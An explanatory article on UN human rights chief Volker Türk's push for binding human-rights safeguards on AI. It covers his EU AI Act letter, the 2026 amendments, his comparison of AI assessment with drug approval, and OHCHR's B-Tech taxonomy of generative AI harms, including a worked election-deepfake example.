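# Volker Türk on human rights safeguards for generative AI

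## Türk, his office and the human rights framework

Volker Türk is an Austrian lawyer who has served since October 2022 as United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's principal human rights official. He heads the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), a UN department based in Geneva. Since February 2023 he has argued that existing human rights law must govern artificial intelligence. He wants binding rules, assessment of AI systems before their release, and a remedy for people whose rights those systems harm, meaning a way to stop or correct the harm or obtain compensation. His early warnings came amid the rise of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. By 2026 he was asking for international limits on the most capable AI systems.

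Türk's job gives him no power to impose these safeguards. He has a public platform, a staff that numbered nearly 1,400 in 2022, and human rights law and principles that governments have accepted, at least formally.

### Career and second term

Türk earned a Master of Laws in Linz and a doctorate in international law in Vienna, with a dissertation on the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and its mandate. He joined the UN in 1991 and spent most of the next three decades at that agency. The United Nations' official biography, *Volker Türk*, lists field posts in Kuwait, Malaysia, Kosovo, Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, then increasingly senior legal posts at headquarters, ending with Assistant High Commissioner for Protection (2015–2019). In that last post he helped develop the Global Compact on Refugees, a legally non-binding agreement among states. He then moved to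 the office of Secretary-General António Guterres, where he coordinated policy across the UN. None of these was a technology post, and he came to AI as a specialist in what states owe to vulnerable people.

The UN General Assembly, made up of all 193 member states, approved Türk's appointment in September 2022. He succeeded Michelle Bachelet of Chile (UN News, 2022), and his four-year term began on 12 October.

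Türk's reappointment for a second term was contested. Brunnstrom (2026), in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*, traced the opposition to his criticism of Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and to his call for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. When the Assembly met on 24 July 2026, the United States asked it to postpone the decision and lost by 63 votes to 27. Russia then proposed an extension of only 81 days, so that the next Secretary-General could choose, and lost by 71 to 19. The Assembly then gave Türk four more years, to October 2030, by 144 votes to 10 with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*. He will be the first High Commissioner to serve two full terms. In the United Nations' transcript, *General Assembly*,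 one delegate objected that the Assembly had reappointed only one of his predecessors, and only for two years.

Russia's delegate remarked afterwards that 71 was Türk's true mandate. This was a debating point, because a government could abstain on the short extension and still back the long one, as many evidently did. The American position matters more for AI because the United States is home to many of the largest AI developers. Its representative warned that Washington would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding" if the Assembly went ahead. China voted in favour.

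Türk also has critics who want him to speak out more. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*, noted complaints that he had been too cautious about Cuba and the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and had not directly used the word "genocide" about Gaza. CIVICUS, in *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*, urged the 144 states that backed him to fund his office, and civil society to press him on the subjects where he has stayed quiet.

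### What the office can and cannot do

The General Assembly created Türk's post in December 1993. Its resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), is still the best guide to a High Commissioner's powers. He may make recommendations to UN bodies, advise a state that asks for advice, hold a dialogue with any government, coordinate the UN's human rights work and report every year. He works under the Secretary-General's authority and must respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. Bodies made up of governments make the decisions. The main one today is the Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states. Türk reports to it, his staff run its secretariat, and it can ask his office for a study or an investigation.

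Much of the office's influence comes from publicity. Its staff monitor, record and publish violations, train officials, and investigate abuses in particular countries at the Council's request. UN Geneva concedes on its page *human rights* that no mechanism can force a government to keep its human rights commitments, even under a legally binding treaty, but says persuasion sometimes works. In 2019 two independent experts appointed by the Council wrote to Armenia about a planned "Children's City" for poor and disabled children, which they feared would segregate the children. Armenia risked only its reputation by ignoring the letter, but in February 2020 it replied that it had dropped the plan. The UN chose this example itself, and the letter may not have been the only reason for Armenia's decision.

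Türk has little formal power over AI. He cannot make law, send inspectors to examine a system before its release, demand a company's test results, or fine anyone. He can write to the legislators and regulators who hold such powers, publish guidance for companies, and say in public what he thinks the law requires. Each of his interventions on AI should therefore be judged by whether anyone with the power to act on it did so.

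### What states owe

Türk relies on human rights law that predates generative AI. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) is a joint commitment without binding force, but two treaties adopted in 1966 bind the states that have ratified them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers privacy, free expression and equal treatment, among other rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes the right to social security.

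Lawyers divide a state's human rights obligations into three duties. To *respect* a right, a government must not violate it. For instance, its police must not use facial recognition to track peaceful demonstrators without lawful grounds. To *protect* a right, the government must guard people against abuse by others, including companies. To *fulfil* a right, it must take steps so that people can enjoy it in practice.

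Arguments about AI rely mostly on the duty to protect, because private companies build most of the systems. The duty is a standard of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible for every abuse a company commits on its territory. It breaches its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse. States largely decide for themselves which steps are appropriate, so a critic can accept every treaty Türk cites and still doubt that it calls for the particular AI law he wants.

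Governments may limit many rights, including privacy, if the limit meets certain conditions. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), an OHCHR report from Bachelet's tenure, applies these conditions to AI. The measure must have a basis in a law that specifies when the authorities may interfere. It must serve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that it can achieve the aim and that no less intrusive measure would do so as well. It must be proportionate, which requires weighing the importance of the aim against the harm to people's rights. It must also leave the essence of the right intact.

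Some measures fail the test outright. In OHCHR's view, it is disproportionate to order telecommunications companies to store everyone's communications data, or to demand biometric identification from welfare claimants who have no alternative. OHCHR also pointed to a system that Dutch authorities had used to detect welfare fraud by pooling data on work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. They had aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods, and a court banned it for infringing the right to privacy.

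Weighing an aim against a harm is a judgement, and two honest officials can reach different conclusions about the same system. The test requires a government to state its aim, show its evidence and explain why it rejected milder options. Even this can be hard when nobody outside the supplier understands how an AI system works.

### What companies owe

Companies are not parties to human rights treaties. The standard for them is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a set of 31 principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. The principles rest on three pillars: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people whom business has harmed.

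"Responsibility" is a deliberately weaker word than "duty". The text expressly creates no new obligations in international law and leaves questions of legal liability mostly to national courts. But the standard applies to companies of every size in every country, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. Obeying local law is not enough to satisfy it, and a company cannot offset a harm in one place with good works in another.

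The Principles also call on governments to consider a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures and, where appropriate, to require companies to report on their effects on human rights. Türk and others who call for binding AI rules can therefore cite the Principles without contradiction, even though they are not binding.

The practical core of the framework is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm it may do to people's rights. For example, a retail chain might carry out due diligence on a chatbot it buys to interview applicants for warehouse jobs by text message, score their answers and pass the best third to a recruiter.

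1. **Assess.** Before launch, the retailer works out whose rights the chatbot might harm. Equal treatment, access to work and privacy are the obvious ones. It consults people who could fare badly, such as applicants writing in a second language, and runs a trial. The chatbot passes 36% of native speakers but only 19% of equally qualified second-language applicants. A study of this kind, of one product or use, is a human rights impact assessment.
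2. **Act.** The retailer puts a named manager in charge, with a budget, and holds back the launch until the scoring no longer rewards fluent prose that the job does not need.
3. **Track.** Once the chatbot is in use, the retailer compares pass rates every quarter and reads the complaints.
4. **Communicate.** It publishes what it found and what it changed, in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the response was adequate.

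If the chatbot has already screened people out unfairly, the retailer also owes them a remedy. For example, a recruiter could reread their applications and offer a new interview or compensation. A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop, and one that contributes to it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of others involved, to reduce any remaining harm. If a company's product or service is only linked to the harm through a business partner, the company should still use its leverage but need not provide the remedy itself. The retailer's position is fairly clear because it makes the hiring decisions. The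 developer that sold it the chatbot has probably contributed if it designed the scoring. If the developer supplied only a general-purpose language model and the retailer wrote the scoring rules, it is much less clear whether the developer contributed, and this affects who should provide a remedy. OHCHR's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies.

The weakness is that the company studies its own product, ranks its own risks and writes its own report. Under the Principles, independent verification "can strengthen" such reporting, but no company has to accept it. Remedy is even less reliable. Courts are meant to be the foundation of the system, but claimants often lack money, lawyers and information. A job applicant may also never learn that she was rejected because of a chatbot's score. In 2021, OHCHR reported a similar problem, finding that workers increasingly received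 little or no explanation of AI-based monitoring.

### The position he inherited

That 2021 study, commissioned by the Human Rights Council, was the office's main statement on AI when Türk arrived. Bachelet used its publication to make a much blunter demand than such reports usually contain. On 15 September 2021, she called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place, and for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Scoop reprinted her press release as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021). JURIST's *UN rights chief calls for safeguards on artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes her as describing an "immense accountability gap" in the handling of data. Her office singled out some facial recognition programs, according to DW's *UN urges moratorium on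 some AI systems* (2021).

OHCHR wanted governments to ban uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, such as social scoring of individuals by the state, or systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds. The moratorium was for high-risk technology that might become acceptable later. Assessing a risk takes time, and without a pause the public bears the harm in the meantime. For everything else, OHCHR wanted the law to be stricter where the risk to rights was higher, an approach it also saw in the AI Act that the European Union was then drafting.

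The case for a pause drew on evidence that developers had deployed tools too soon. OHCHR cited an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, which had found none of them fit for clinical use. It also cited research showing only a weak link between facial expressions and emotions, although vendors were offering software to infer emotions from expressions. This evidence is decent support for pausing those products but weaker support for a general pause. The call was not binding, and it left much of the meaning of "serious risk" and "adequate safeguards" for others to define.

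The systems that worried Bachelet's office in 2021 mostly sorted, scored, identified or recommended. The office's examples came from policing and border control, welfare, the workplace and social media. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the seventh week of Türk's first term.

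## The 2023 call for regulation and the letter on the EU AI Act

Türk's public campaign on AI began on 18 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. "Human agency, human dignity and all human rights are at serious risk," he said in remarks Dawn (2023) printed the next day. That week, more than 60 states, including the United States and China, had called for rules on military AI. Türk wanted business and governments to develop "effective guardrails" quickly and promised his office's expertise, but did not describe the guardrails.

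### The speech of July 2023

Türk called for regulation on 12 July 2023, at a side event of the Human Rights Council. In *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights*, Türk (2023) accepted that AI could speed up science and give more people access to knowledge. But he said the benefits had to outweigh the risks, and that this required limits in the form of regulation.

Most of the harms he named involved governments. He said AI could entrench authoritarian rule, control lethal weapons and strengthen censorship, and facial recognition could end privacy in public places. He also said software that predicts who will commit a crime had already reinforced discrimination and undermined the presumption of innocence. ChatGPT had prompted the debate, but few of these harms concerned generative AI.

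Türk compared two ways of regulating. In one, developers identify and reduce the risks of their own systems, with few detailed rules. He objected that this leaves too much to private companies, as the companies themselves say, and leaves obvious gaps in the rules. He preferred the other, which applies human rights requirements throughout a system's life, from the choice of training data to design, release and use. Such rules can catch problems that a check at a single stage would miss. For instance, a hiring tool trained on a company's past recruits picks up the bias in that data. A police force may also buy an accurate face-matching system and then misuse it at a peaceful demonstration.

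Türk probably drew the contrast too sharply, because a law can grade systems by risk and still impose binding duties, as the EU's draft did. Within months he was endorsing risk grades himself. His real objection was to self-assessment, and even that is slightly awkward for him because the UN Guiding Principles also rely on companies to assess their own products.

Türk wanted four things from regulation. Lawmakers should start with the people AI harms, especially women and minorities, and give them a say. The rules should require assessments of the risks to human rights before, during and after a system's use, backed by independent oversight and access to remedy. Governments should enforce existing laws, such as those on data protection and competition. Finally, democratic legislatures should write the rules and not accept the industry's assurances about self-regulation, a lesson he drew from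 social media.

Türk also wanted states to ban or suspend any AI technology that could not comply with human rights law. This was milder than the moratorium Bachelet had sought in 2021.

Türk proposed a modest role for the UN. It could bring governments and companies together, and states could explore creating an international advisory body for especially risky technologies, an idea Guterres shared. The body would publish its deliberations and make recommendations, but Türk did not suggest that it inspect or license anything. Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI that October.

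Digital rights groups welcomed Türk's call. On 28 July the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights published its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), with more than 50 signatories, including Amnesty International and the World Wide Web Foundation. The statement repeated most of his list. It also credited him with calling for a global agreement on AI regulation, which went further than the advisory body in his speech. The same day, the Institute for Human Rights and Business complained in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) that human rights had hardly featured in government and company plans for AI. But it was less confident than Türk about legislatures, warning that elected officials barely understood the technology and should not regulate it alone.

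### The letter and the bans

On 8 November Türk sent an open letter to the three institutions negotiating the final text of the EU's AI Act. These were the European Parliament, the Council (which represents member governments) and the European Commission, which had proposed the Act. The draft banned some uses of AI, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and left most others alone. The website Civic Space Watch reprinted the letter as Türk's *UNITED NATIONS* (2023). In the letter's annex, his office sided with Parliament on surveillance and impact assessments, and against the Council on national security. The institutions reached a deal a month later and adopted the Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in June 2024.

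On bans, Türk got part of almost everything he supported.

| Türk's position | The adopted Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban untargeted scraping of face images for recognition databases | Article 5(1)(e) bans untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | Met |
| Ban systems that infer emotions | Article 5(1)(f) bans them only in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions | Partly met |
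| Ban individual crime prediction | Article 5(1)(d) bans it only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Ban biometric sorting by skin colour, gender or other protected traits | Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but does not list gender | Partly met |
| Strictly limit or prohibit remote biometric surveillance, with praise for Parliament's tough position | Article 5(1)(h) bans live identification by police in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes | Partly met |

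Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority before using live identification. They may also search recorded footage for a suspect, under the looser conditions of Article 26(10).

The ban on emotion recognition prevents an employer from using software to read an employee's mood from her face, but a border guard may use a similar tool on an asylum seeker if other laws permit it, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. Türk's office had objected that such tools often lack a scientific basis, which is just as much a problem at a border.

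### High-risk systems and impact assessments

Türk asked legislators to classify systems by their likely harm to human rights as well as by technical safety. Legislators largely agreed, and Article 6 and Annex III of the Act treat AI as high-risk in recruitment, education, credit scoring, welfare, policing and migration, among other areas.

He also opposed a proposal to let companies decide that their own systems were not high-risk, which he thought would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement. More than 115 civil society organisations had criticised the same loophole that September, according to EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The legislators kept it despite Türk's request, but narrowed it. Under Article 6(3), the developer of a listed system may opt out if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts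 documents by type. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the developer of the retail chain's hiring chatbot, which scores applicants, could not opt out. A developer that does opt out must record its reasons and register the system, and a regulator can overrule it under Article 80. These safeguards could work if regulators check the register.

Türk went into most detail on fundamental rights impact assessments, the EU's term for human rights impact assessments by organisations that use AI. He wanted public and private users to carry them out throughout a system's life, publish the results, and involve the people affected as well as independent public authorities. He cited his office's B-Tech work with leading AI companies as evidence that this was feasible. That work is fair evidence that willing companies can do such assessments, but weak evidence about reluctant ones.

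Article 27 partly meets this request by adopting the idea on a much smaller scale. Public bodies must assess most high-risk systems before first using them, as must private companies that provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most other private companies do not have to, and the retail chain could launch its chatbot without an assessment, although the chatbot's developer must manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9. An organisation that carries out an assessment must send the results to a regulator, but it does not need approval or have to consult the people affected under the article.

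### Standards, security and remedy

Much of the Act will work through technical standards. Under Article 40, a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Standards bodies therefore have considerable power over people's rights, and Türk wanted free public access to the standards, court oversight, and money for groups that could not afford to take part. The Act calls for balanced representation but provides for neither free access nor new funds. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the case for free access in *Public.Resource.Org*, a separate dispute over toy safety standards.

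The Act went entirely against Türk on national security. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and border agencies must follow the Act, but they register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. Türk had argued that these fields need stronger safeguards than others because the tools are intrusive and often affect marginalised people most. Three weeks after his letter, campaigners pressed the Council on the same point in Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023).

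Remedy had been central to his July speech, though the letter raised it only in connection with standards. The Act provides at best part of what the speech called for. Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator, and Article 86 lets them demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. A rejected job applicant could thus learn what part the chatbot played, but the Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to sue under another law. The Commission had proposed a directive to make lawsuits over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

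None of these results shows that the letter changed the law. Parliament had settled its position in June 2023, five months before Türk wrote, and many others were asking for the same things. Statewatch's *Open letter*, for example, called for impact assessments for all high-risk systems, coverage of national security and no self-exemption. There is some evidence that campaigners found Türk useful. In Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), a coalition cited his backing for Parliament's bans as the final talks dragged on. The negotiators still weakened several of those bans.

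### The 2026 amendments

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week before that date.

It did so through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The trade body Leaseurope reported that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Article 27 assessments apply only to high-risk systems, so they are presumably delayed too. Before the amendments passed, Agent Liability EU expected the assessments to move to December 2027. If these dates hold, the impact assessments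 Türk asked for in 2023 will begin more than four years after his letter.

Some of the changes relate to Türk's other concerns. The EU widened the legal grounds on which companies may process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help uncover discrimination, though with some loss of privacy. The EU also changed the rules on registering high-risk systems, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists among the main amendments. It also banned AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Unlike the bans Türk discussed in 2023, it specifically targets generative AI.

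### Assessment before release

In 2026 Türk began to defend assessment before release by comparing AI with medicine. Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, interviewed him for UN News at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. Türk said that drug companies may test a product for a long time to identify its risks before they sell it. He wanted AI companies to carry out a human rights impact assessment when they design, roll out and market their tools. He said that developers he had met often had only a superficial knowledge of fundamental principles, and he compared what they might create to Frankenstein's monster. As an example of the havoc that can follow, he cited the hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar.

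He developed the comparison in Geneva on 7 July, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held alongside the AI for Good summit. He said a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to the UN transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. Many drugs fail on the way, and mistakes still happen. "Are we taking the same care with artificial intelligence?" he asked. He complained that the public has to accept on faith that AI will improve people's lives.

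Türk wants the burden of proof for AI to work as it does for drugs, where the company must show that its product is safe enough to sell and patients do not have to prove that it is dangerous. He wants this because the people AI harms often cannot see how it works or whom to blame. Because "responsibility can disappear into the system" when a machine makes the decision, he also wants a named person to have the authority, competence, time, independence and power to alter or stop a system once it is in use. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires competence, training and authority for those who oversee high-risk systems, but does not mention time or independence.

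Drug trials work because they test something narrow. Researchers give a set dose to patients with one condition, give other patients a placebo or the existing treatment, and compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as five-year survival. A general-purpose model has no such defined use. It may draft a letter, tutor a child and advise someone on an asylum claim, and its developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with it. Dignity also has no agreed measure. Later in the Geneva session, Morocco's minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni argued that nobody can measure, or even perceive, how an algorithm manipulates a child's psychology.

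The comparison works better for a particular application, such as the hiring chatbot, which has a defined use and pass rates that can be measured. Developers could test a model for general faults, and each organisation could test its own use. The EU Act divides the work roughly this way. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, while separate duties cover high-risk uses. Türk's request for assessment during and after use also allows for unforeseen harms, much as drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them.

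A bigger difference is that a drug regulator reviews the evidence and can refuse to let the product be sold. Under the assessment Türk demanded in New Delhi, the company would study its own system, and could release it despite finding a serious risk unless a law stopped it. He has called for independent oversight, but he did not propose an authority that could keep a model off the market in either New Delhi or Geneva. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems likewise check their own compliance under Article 43 of the EU Act. Taken literally, the drug comparison supports a much stricter regime than the one he has asked for.

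### The innovation objection

Critics reply that caution also harms people. The think tank CEPA argues against AI-specific rules in medicine and would apply the same safety standards whether or not a doctor uses AI. It cites a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17%, and a 12-week delay by 26%. If AI can make care cheaper and quicker, rules that slow its adoption may lead to more deaths.

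Raposo (2026) makes a similar complaint about the EU's own law in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Vagueness is also a problem. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's standards must balance detail and legal clarity with enough flexibility for new technology. That is difficult for accuracy or cybersecurity, and more difficult for a right such as free expression.

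In Geneva, Türk answered the objection that regulation hinders innovation by saying "it is not a trade-off". Nobody regards safety standards for medicines, cars or aircraft as obstacles to progress, he said, and they "are the reason why people trust those technologies in the first place". He has a point, since a hospital is unlikely to buy a diagnostic tool that its doctors do not trust. But his reply ignores the patients who go without a good drug while it is being assessed, and he had just told his audience that the wait can last 10 to 15 years. He would do better to admit the trade-off and argue that assessment is worth the time where the possible harm is grave, which is how his own office had reasoned about risk in 2021. He and CEPA both want governments to apply existing safety law to AI, but they disagree about whether that law is enough.

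## Guidance on generative AI for companies and standards bodies

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Türk's office was writing guidance that companies could use without waiting for a law. B-Tech, the OHCHR project that applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies, did this work. It publishes papers, meets company staff and runs workshops, but it cannot require companies to follow its advice.

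B-Tech's papers on generative AI include a catalogue of harms, the *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*. B-Tech had recently released the papers when it held a summit about them in Geneva on 30 November 2023, according to *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024), by the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Three organisations helped to develop them: BSR, a business network and consultancy; Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles; and GNI, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and investors. Their knowledge of the industry probably makes the guidance more practical, but BSR and GNI also have large technology companies as members.

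### How the taxonomy works

The taxonomy starts from rights in international law and identifies how generative AI could harm each one, whereas developers often sort a model's faults by technical type, such as false statements or offensive output. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a living person makes the same kind of technical error as one that invents the date of a medieval battle, but only the first damages somebody's reputation. This approach directs attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, and gives companies, regulators and campaigners a shared language.

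The taxonomy covers ten rights or groups of rights, shown here with one typical harm for each.

| Right | How generative AI can harm it |
|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Someone makes sexual images of a colleague without her consent |
| Equality and protection from discrimination | An image generator draws doctors as white men and cleaners as dark-skinned women |
| Privacy | A chatbot reveals a private phone number from its training data |
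| Property | A developer trains a model on an illustrator's work without permission |
| Freedom of thought and opinion | A chatbot that a lonely user trusts covertly steers his political views |
| Free expression and access to information | Floods of invented news stories bury accurate ones |
| Taking part in public affairs | A cloned voice tells voters the wrong polling date |
| Work | A publisher replaces its translators with a model |
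| Rights of the child | Someone turns a school photograph into a sexual image |
| Culture, art and science | Models trained mostly on English serve speakers of small languages badly |

The right to property has a weaker legal basis than the other rights. The Universal Declaration includes it, but neither of the two 1966 treaties contains a general right to property.

Most of these harms existed before generative AI, but the technology makes them easier to inflict and more widespread. In *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), an OHCHR official said that consent was already a problem with personal data and that generative AI can take it to a new scale. Propaganda, forged photographs and stereotypes fit the same pattern. A few harms are closer to new. A model can generate a false accusation against a real person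 without anyone intending to lie, and a chatbot can tailor its persuasion to each of a million users at once.

### A fabricated video before a vote

Suppose a woman is running for mayor in a city of 300,000 voters. Thirty-six hours before the polls open, an anonymous account posts a video, made with a commercial video generator, in which she appears to admit taking a bribe. By the next evening, 80,000 voters have watched it.

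The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers most of the harm. Article 17 protects the candidate's reputation. Article 25 protects her right to stand in a genuine election and voters' right to choose freely. Article 19 protects voters' right to form opinions without interference and to receive information. People who never see the video may also be harmed, because once convincing fakes are common, a politician caught in a genuine recording can call it fake. The Stanford law professor Nate Persily, speaking at an event with Türk in February 2024, feared that people "will be disbelieving in true stuff", according to The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024).

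By the Guiding Principles' tests of severity, the harm is serious in scale, because the lie alleges a crime and bears on a public decision, and it affects more than a quarter of the electorate. Timing matters most because it determines whether the harm can be undone. Six months earlier, the candidate could have disproved the video and many viewers would have heard the correction. With 36 hours left, many will not hear it, and after the count only a new election could repair the result. The same video therefore does much more severe harm in the last week of a campaign, and companies can plan for that week.

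The forger caused the harm. Everyone else should act according to how closely they are connected to it and how much leverage they have. These are the two factors in BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*.

The developer should have tested before release whether its generator would show a real candidate saying things they never said, blocked such requests, and labeled its videos as AI-made. If it could foresee this misuse and did nothing, it has arguably contributed to the harm and owes the candidate a remedy. The most useful remedy that weekend would be a public statement that its tool made the video.

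The platform should check the complaint within hours, stop recommending the video, label or remove it, and show a correction to the people who watched it. It should also let the uploader appeal, because some videos that politicians call fake are real or satirical.

The state must protect both the candidate and the voters. It could pass a narrow law against knowingly deceptive fakes of candidates, and give a court or an independent electoral body the means to rule on them quickly. It must also respect free expression, so any restriction has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. City hall should have no power to take videos down, since the sitting mayor may be the candidate's opponent.

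### Türk's warnings about 2024

At the Geneva summit on 30 November 2023, Türk called generative AI "a paradox of progress" that could help solve hard problems but also undermine human dignity. He warned that fakes and disinformation could play a role in the coming year's elections. He also said the Guiding Principles might not be enough without law and international rules, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*, and asked technology companies to contribute to remedies for victims.

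In February 2024 Türk met OpenAI, Meta and Google in California. He told an audience at Stanford that AI could make "powerful propaganda" cheaply. In Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers* (2024), he said that politicians or outsiders could use personal data to play on each group's fears, which he described as "almost" brainwashing. He thought the companies were thinking about elections but said, "I don't have the data to know whether it's enough." On 4 March he told the Human Rights Council that he was "profoundly concerned by the prospect of intense disinformation campaigns", according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Excerpts from Türk's global update to the Human Rights Council* (2024). More than 60 countries, with nearly half the world's people, were due to vote that year.

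Campaigns used generative AI widely. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by an international panel of researchers, analysed 215 incidents in a dataset covering 50 countries, or about four per country. The researchers worked from media reports, so they would have missed any incidents that journalists did not notice. The count also doesn't measure how many votes the incidents changed.

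Studies of AI's effect on elections found little. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told Parliament that the effect was small because AI produced little misleading content compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The institute's security centre had found no evidence that AI disinformation measurably altered a result in the UK, the EU, Taiwan or India. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the centre found far more AI disinformation in the US presidential race, though still a moderate amount.

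These findings do not refute Türk, who warned of a risk but did not predict that AI would decide any election. They do suggest that he overrated AI compared with older ways of misleading voters. However, they concern the tools of 2024, and the Munich Security Conference expected the danger to grow as persuasive AI improves and AI-made content spreads.

The taxonomy could not have settled this dispute because it does not measure how often fake videos appear or how many people believe them. Companies and governments can use it to identify which rights a fake video engages and who should respond, even if the video changes no votes, because the candidate's reputation has still suffered. But they also need incident counts, surveys and experiments before they can sensibly decide how to divide money between tackling fake videos and, say, discrimination in hiring.

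### Whether companies use the guidance

Some evidence suggests that companies take the general approach seriously. Google's head of human rights, Alex Walden, said at Stanford that many companies, including Google, apply the Guiding Principles. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* examines the whole industry and recommends how each kind of company should address the risks. But Walden was describing her own employer, and an industry-wide study does not show how any one company used it. Neither is evidence that a developer delayed, changed or cancelled a product because of B-Tech's taxonomy.

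The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a group of independent experts, studied states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) reports that the group told the Council many of them do so without adequate human rights safeguards. The group asked states to make human rights due diligence mandatory.

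Türk told companies in 2024 that "you have already existing obligations and you need to apply them". This overstates the law, because the Guiding Principles are not binding on companies. Opening the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva on 24 November 2025, he said that some governments were rolling back laws that require companies to respect human rights, and urged them to reverse course. He also backed the slow negotiations on a binding treaty, and pointed to courts in Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Thailand and the United States that had recently found companies could be held accountable for abuses.

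In this speech, Türk warned that generative AI could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster", according to BSS's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025). He used the same image three months later in New Delhi. He listed privacy, political participation, free expression and work among the rights under threat, and said human rights "can be the first casualty" when powerful technology companies introduce such tools. In California he had made a gentler comparison, with Homunculus, the artificial being in Goethe's *Faust* who, in Türk's telling, takes on humanity's faults along with its knowledge. That comparison puts less of the blame on the makers than the Frankenstein one does.

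UN News' *UN rights chief* reports that Türk announced a Helpdesk on Business and Human Rights, through which OHCHR would advise governments, companies and civil society. The helpdesk could help a firm such as the retail chain with the hiring chatbot, which may have no human rights specialist. It will do less about a company that knows what the Principles require and chooses not to comply. Türk said in the same speech that his office needed more resources.

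### Who writes the technical standards

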